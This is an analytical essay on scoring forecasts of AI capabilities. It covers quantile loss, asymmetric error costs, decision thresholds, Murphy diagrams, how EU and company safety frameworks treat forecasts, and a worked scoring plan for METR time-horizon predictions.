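Suppose a company loses 9 units for each hour that a time-horizon forecast is too low and 1 unit for each hour that it is too high. Let *p* be the probability that the outcome is below the forecast. Raising the forecast by an hour costs about 1 unit if the outcome is below it and saves about 9 if the outcome is above it. The expected cost therefore changes by

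*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

This is negative until *p* reaches 0.9, so the best forecast is the 90th percentile. In general, if the penalty is *a* for each hour the forecast is too low and *b* for each hour it is too high, the best forecast is the quantile at level *a*/(*a* + *b*). Quantile loss at 0.9 penalizes the two errors in the same nine-to-one ratio (0.9 to 0.1), so it is the right score for this forecast.

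Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a median of 24 hours and, if it was lognormal, a 90th percentile of about 51 hours. A company that believed this forecast and faced these costs would expect to lose about 80 units if it planned for 24 hours and about 40 if it planned for 51.

Pearse and colleagues measure how uneven a penalty is by comparing forecasts that are too low and too high by the same factor. Under absolute error, a forecast of half the outcome gets half the penalty of a forecast of double the outcome. Quantile loss at 0.9 penalises the low forecast 4.5 times as much as the high one if the grader uses hours and nine times as much if the grader uses logarithms, although the best answer is the 90th percentile in both cases.

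Other measures that penalize low and high forecasts unequally have different best answers. For example, a grader might use squared error and multiply it by nine when the forecast is too low. If 2, 8 and 32 hours are equally likely, the best answer is then about 27 hours, while the 90th percentile is 32. Statisticians call this target an expectile. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) interpret it as the highest price worth paying for an investment when profits and losses are taxed differently. Pearse and colleagues recommend a family of measures with an adjustable setting. One setting gives squared error divided by the forecast, for which the best answer here is about 19 hours, the square root of the average squared outcome. These measures are legitimate for their own targets, but the 90th percentile is much easier to explain to forecasters and readers.

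### When readers mistake caution for a central estimate

A company that mistakes Cotra's 90th percentile of 51 hours for her median will probably add its own safety margin. If it assumes the same uncertainty as she did, it will calculate a 90th percentile of 107 hours. Under her original beliefs, the chance of exceeding 107 hours is only 0.5%. The company would be acting as if each hour of underestimation were about 190 times as bad as each hour of overestimation, although it believes it is only nine times as bad.

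The forecaster's reputation suffers as well. Someone who reports accurate 90th percentiles on five unrelated questions has a 59% chance of being too high on all five. Readers who mistake these for central estimates will conclude that she always exaggerates, and may ignore her next warning.

For arrival dates, the cautious number is the 10th percentile, because the danger is that a capability arrives early. A forecaster whose 10th percentile is 2028 thinks the capability will probably arrive later. Publishing the median beside the cautious number, with both clearly labelled, would prevent most misreadings of the cautious number as a best guess.

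### When to act on a probability

For a yes/no danger, suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. If the probability of the danger is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. The precaution is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If delaying a release costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, the company should delay when the probability of that loss exceeds 5%. If the delay has only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold rises to 10%.

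An unnecessary precaution wastes *C*, and a missed danger costs *L* − *C* more than the precaution would have. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, *L* is ten times *C* and the threshold is 10%. A company could then prepare for 40-hour tasks whenever the chance of a time horizon above 40 hours is more than 10%, which is the same as preparing whenever the 90th percentile is above 40 hours.

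One honest probability forecast serves readers who weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently. If a forecaster believes that the risk is 6%, a company with a 5% threshold will take precautions and one with a 20% threshold will not. If she says 25% to be safe, both will take precautions, and her expected Brier score will be 0.036 worse.

If a grader multiplied the Brier penalty by nine whenever the danger occurs, the forecaster would do best to exaggerate and report 36%. A reader who knew the multiplier could recover her actual estimate of 6%, but anyone else would be badly misled. A grader who cares most about decisions made at low probabilities would do better to give low cut-offs more weight, which keeps the rule proper.

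The threshold is hard to use if nobody knows the possible loss. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the precaution, the threshold is 0.1%, and no feasible track record could show whether a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 0.5%. A company then has to decide how cautious to be without a well-tested probability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That is a cautious standard for a decision, but nobody can score it as a forecast, because "cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 40%.

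Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that studies of harmful uplift should treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. But they keep the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, which equals the chance of missing an effect of that size. Treating a miss as worse would require accepting a higher chance of a false alarm than of a miss.

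For new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with an ordinary regression, and running a human trial when the prediction passes a preset level. A worried developer can then lower that level without changing the prediction. Keeping the prediction separate from the caution also seems best for published AI forecasts, which companies, governments and researchers all read. A score that penalizes missed dangers more than false alarms is more reasonable when the forecaster has one client, for whom the harm from each kind of error is known and stable.

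### Murphy diagrams

A forecaster can be the best choice for one threshold and a poor one for another. Ehm and colleagues propose showing this with a graph they call a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The horizontal axis shows the threshold *c*, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. The vertical axis shows how much more a person using the forecasts would lose, on average, than someone who knew the outcomes. The loss is *c* for an unnecessary precaution, 1 − *c* for a missed danger and zero for a correct decision.

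The next table gives four points on such a graph for the earlier example, in which 30 of 100 models fail a safety test. Five of the failures are in one group of 50 models and 25 are in the other.

| Forecasts | *c* = 5% | *c* = 20% | *c* = 40% | *c* = 55% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every model | 0.035 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.135 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 50% for the two groups | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
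| 0% and 60% for the two groups | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.18 |

The forecaster who says 10% and 50% is no worse than the other two at any threshold. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of the scores at these thresholds, so none can rank her below either of the other two. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance.

The curves of the other two forecasters cross. The one who says 0% or 60% has the better Brier score, which is twice the area under the curve. But a company that delays releases at a 5% risk would do better with the forecaster who says 30% every time, even though she can't tell the models apart. If a delay costs $10 million and a failure costs $200 million, her forecasts lead to 70 unnecessary delays, costing $700 million. The other forecaster's lead to 25 unnecessary delays and five missed failures, which together cost $1.2 billion more than perfect foresight.

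*Facets of Forecast Evaluation* (Jordan, 2016) describes the diagrams as a way for readers to check whether a claim that one forecaster is better is consistent with their own preferences. The diagrams also work for quantiles. For forecasts of the 90th percentile of the time horizon, the horizontal axis would show the time horizon, in hours, at which a company starts preparing. A forecast that fails to trigger preparations in time would receive a penalty of 0.9, and one that triggers them unnecessarily would receive a penalty of 0.1.

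If two forecasters make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one does at least as well at every threshold. Real forecasters are rarely ideal, so their curves often cross. The curves are also uncertain when there are few outcomes. Ehm and colleagues compare two methods of forecasting wind speed and draw a 95% confidence band around the difference between them. AI forecasters have far fewer resolved questions than wind forecasters, so their bands would be much wider. When a reader checks many thresholds, a few differences are also likely to look significant by chance.

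### What current rules and company frameworks require

The EU's voluntary code of practice requires companies to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, but lets them choose the target. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires only an estimate of when a company can "reasonably foresee" this happening. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

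A company that sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2029 could defend either year as its estimate. A range of 2027 to 2029 would also be ambiguous unless the company said how likely the date is to fall within it. The code's provision on timelines doesn't specify an error measure. For the risks themselves, the code also accepts verbal estimates such as "unlikely", which graders can't score until someone converts them to numbers.

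The code comes closest to requiring a later check in its rules on safety margins. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, their margin must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't know that accuracy without keeping its old estimates and comparing them with what happened. Companies must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, which would be a natural time to grade the previous year's forecasts.

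The lack of a rule on which estimate to report matters more if regulators combine the estimates. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies and officials have discussed merging estimates from different companies into an industry-wide view. Suppose three companies all have a median forecast of 24 months and are uncertain by a factor of 2. If two report their medians and one reports its 10th percentile, about 10 months, the average is 19 months, and the industry would appear to expect the danger five months sooner than any company's median forecast. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its AI Office will review the code at least every two years and can issue guidance. That guidance could ask every company for the same three percentiles.

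Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a forecast in one of its danger thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic's staff "observe or expect" progress at double the previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. The policy defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year, but it doesn't define how likely the doubling must be before staff "expect" it. If missing the acceleration would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, 10% would be a sensible threshold, though many readers would probably take "expect" to mean more than 50%.

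Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to review changes in safety practices, decisions to use new models internally and any missed safety goals, but not the accuracy of earlier capability forecasts. Anthropic's promise to grade its progress towards its safety goals openly is useful, but a company can meet all its goals for safeguards and still be badly wrong about when it will need them.

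OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk tiers for cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company that follows the EU code would need a timeline estimate for each of these four risks, so a common format would make its forecasts easier to compare with its competitors'.

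Some of this vagueness may reflect the state of the field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus as AI changes quickly. But regulators can ask companies to label their percentiles without first settling how dangerous AI is.

### A scoring plan for one forecast

An organiser who wants forecasts of the time horizon in twelve months could publish the following rules before anyone enters.

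| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | The longest 50% time horizon that METR reports for any AI system released by 5 December 2027, using its current tasks |
| Targets | The forecaster's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile |
| Scale | Doublings (base-2 logarithms of hours) |
| Measure | Quantile loss for each percentile, added together |
| Baselines | No change, and a continuation of the recent trend |
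| Upper limit | 320 hours |
| Last date for results | 5 March 2028 |

The three percentiles let readers choose the number that suits their costs, which the organiser doesn't need to know.

The baselines show whether the forecasters add anything to a simple rule. A no-change baseline would have a median of about 40 hours. METR's estimates rose to that level from about 12 hours in roughly nine months, so a baseline that continues that growth rate for a year would have a median of about 200 hours. The organiser also has to choose a spread for each baseline, such as half the median for the 10th percentile and double the median for the 90th.

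Any outcome or entry above the upper limit of 320 hours counts as 320, including a result that METR reports only as too long to measure. If the organiser cancelled the question in those cases, the longest horizons would drop out of the record and low forecasts would look better than they were. Honest percentiles still get the best expected score, because the limit can make two outcomes equal but never reverses their order. The score can't distinguish a forecast of 400 hours from one of 4,000, so the organiser should set the limit as high as METR's tasks allow.

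If METR publishes nothing by the deadline for an unrelated reason, the organiser cancels the question for everyone and includes it in a published count of cancellations. If METR replaces its tasks, the organiser uses a method chosen in advance to convert the result, based on systems measured on both the old and new tasks.

Suppose a forecaster enters 80, 160 and 320 hours, and the outcome is 100.

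| Percentile | Entry | Signed error in doublings | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 80 hours | −0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Median | 160 hours | +0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 90th | 320 hours | +1.68 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Her total is 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the trend and 1.18 for no change. The weight on the 90th percentile would have been 0.9 if the outcome had been above her entry. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, the organiser should also show each score at both ends of METR's confidence interval.

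After twenty or thirty questions from different sources, the organiser can publish the forecaster's average penalty, the average signed error of her medians, and the share of outcomes above each of her percentiles. If 30% of outcomes are above her 90th percentiles, companies that rely on those percentiles are taking three times the risk they intended, even if her average penalty is the lowest in the contest.
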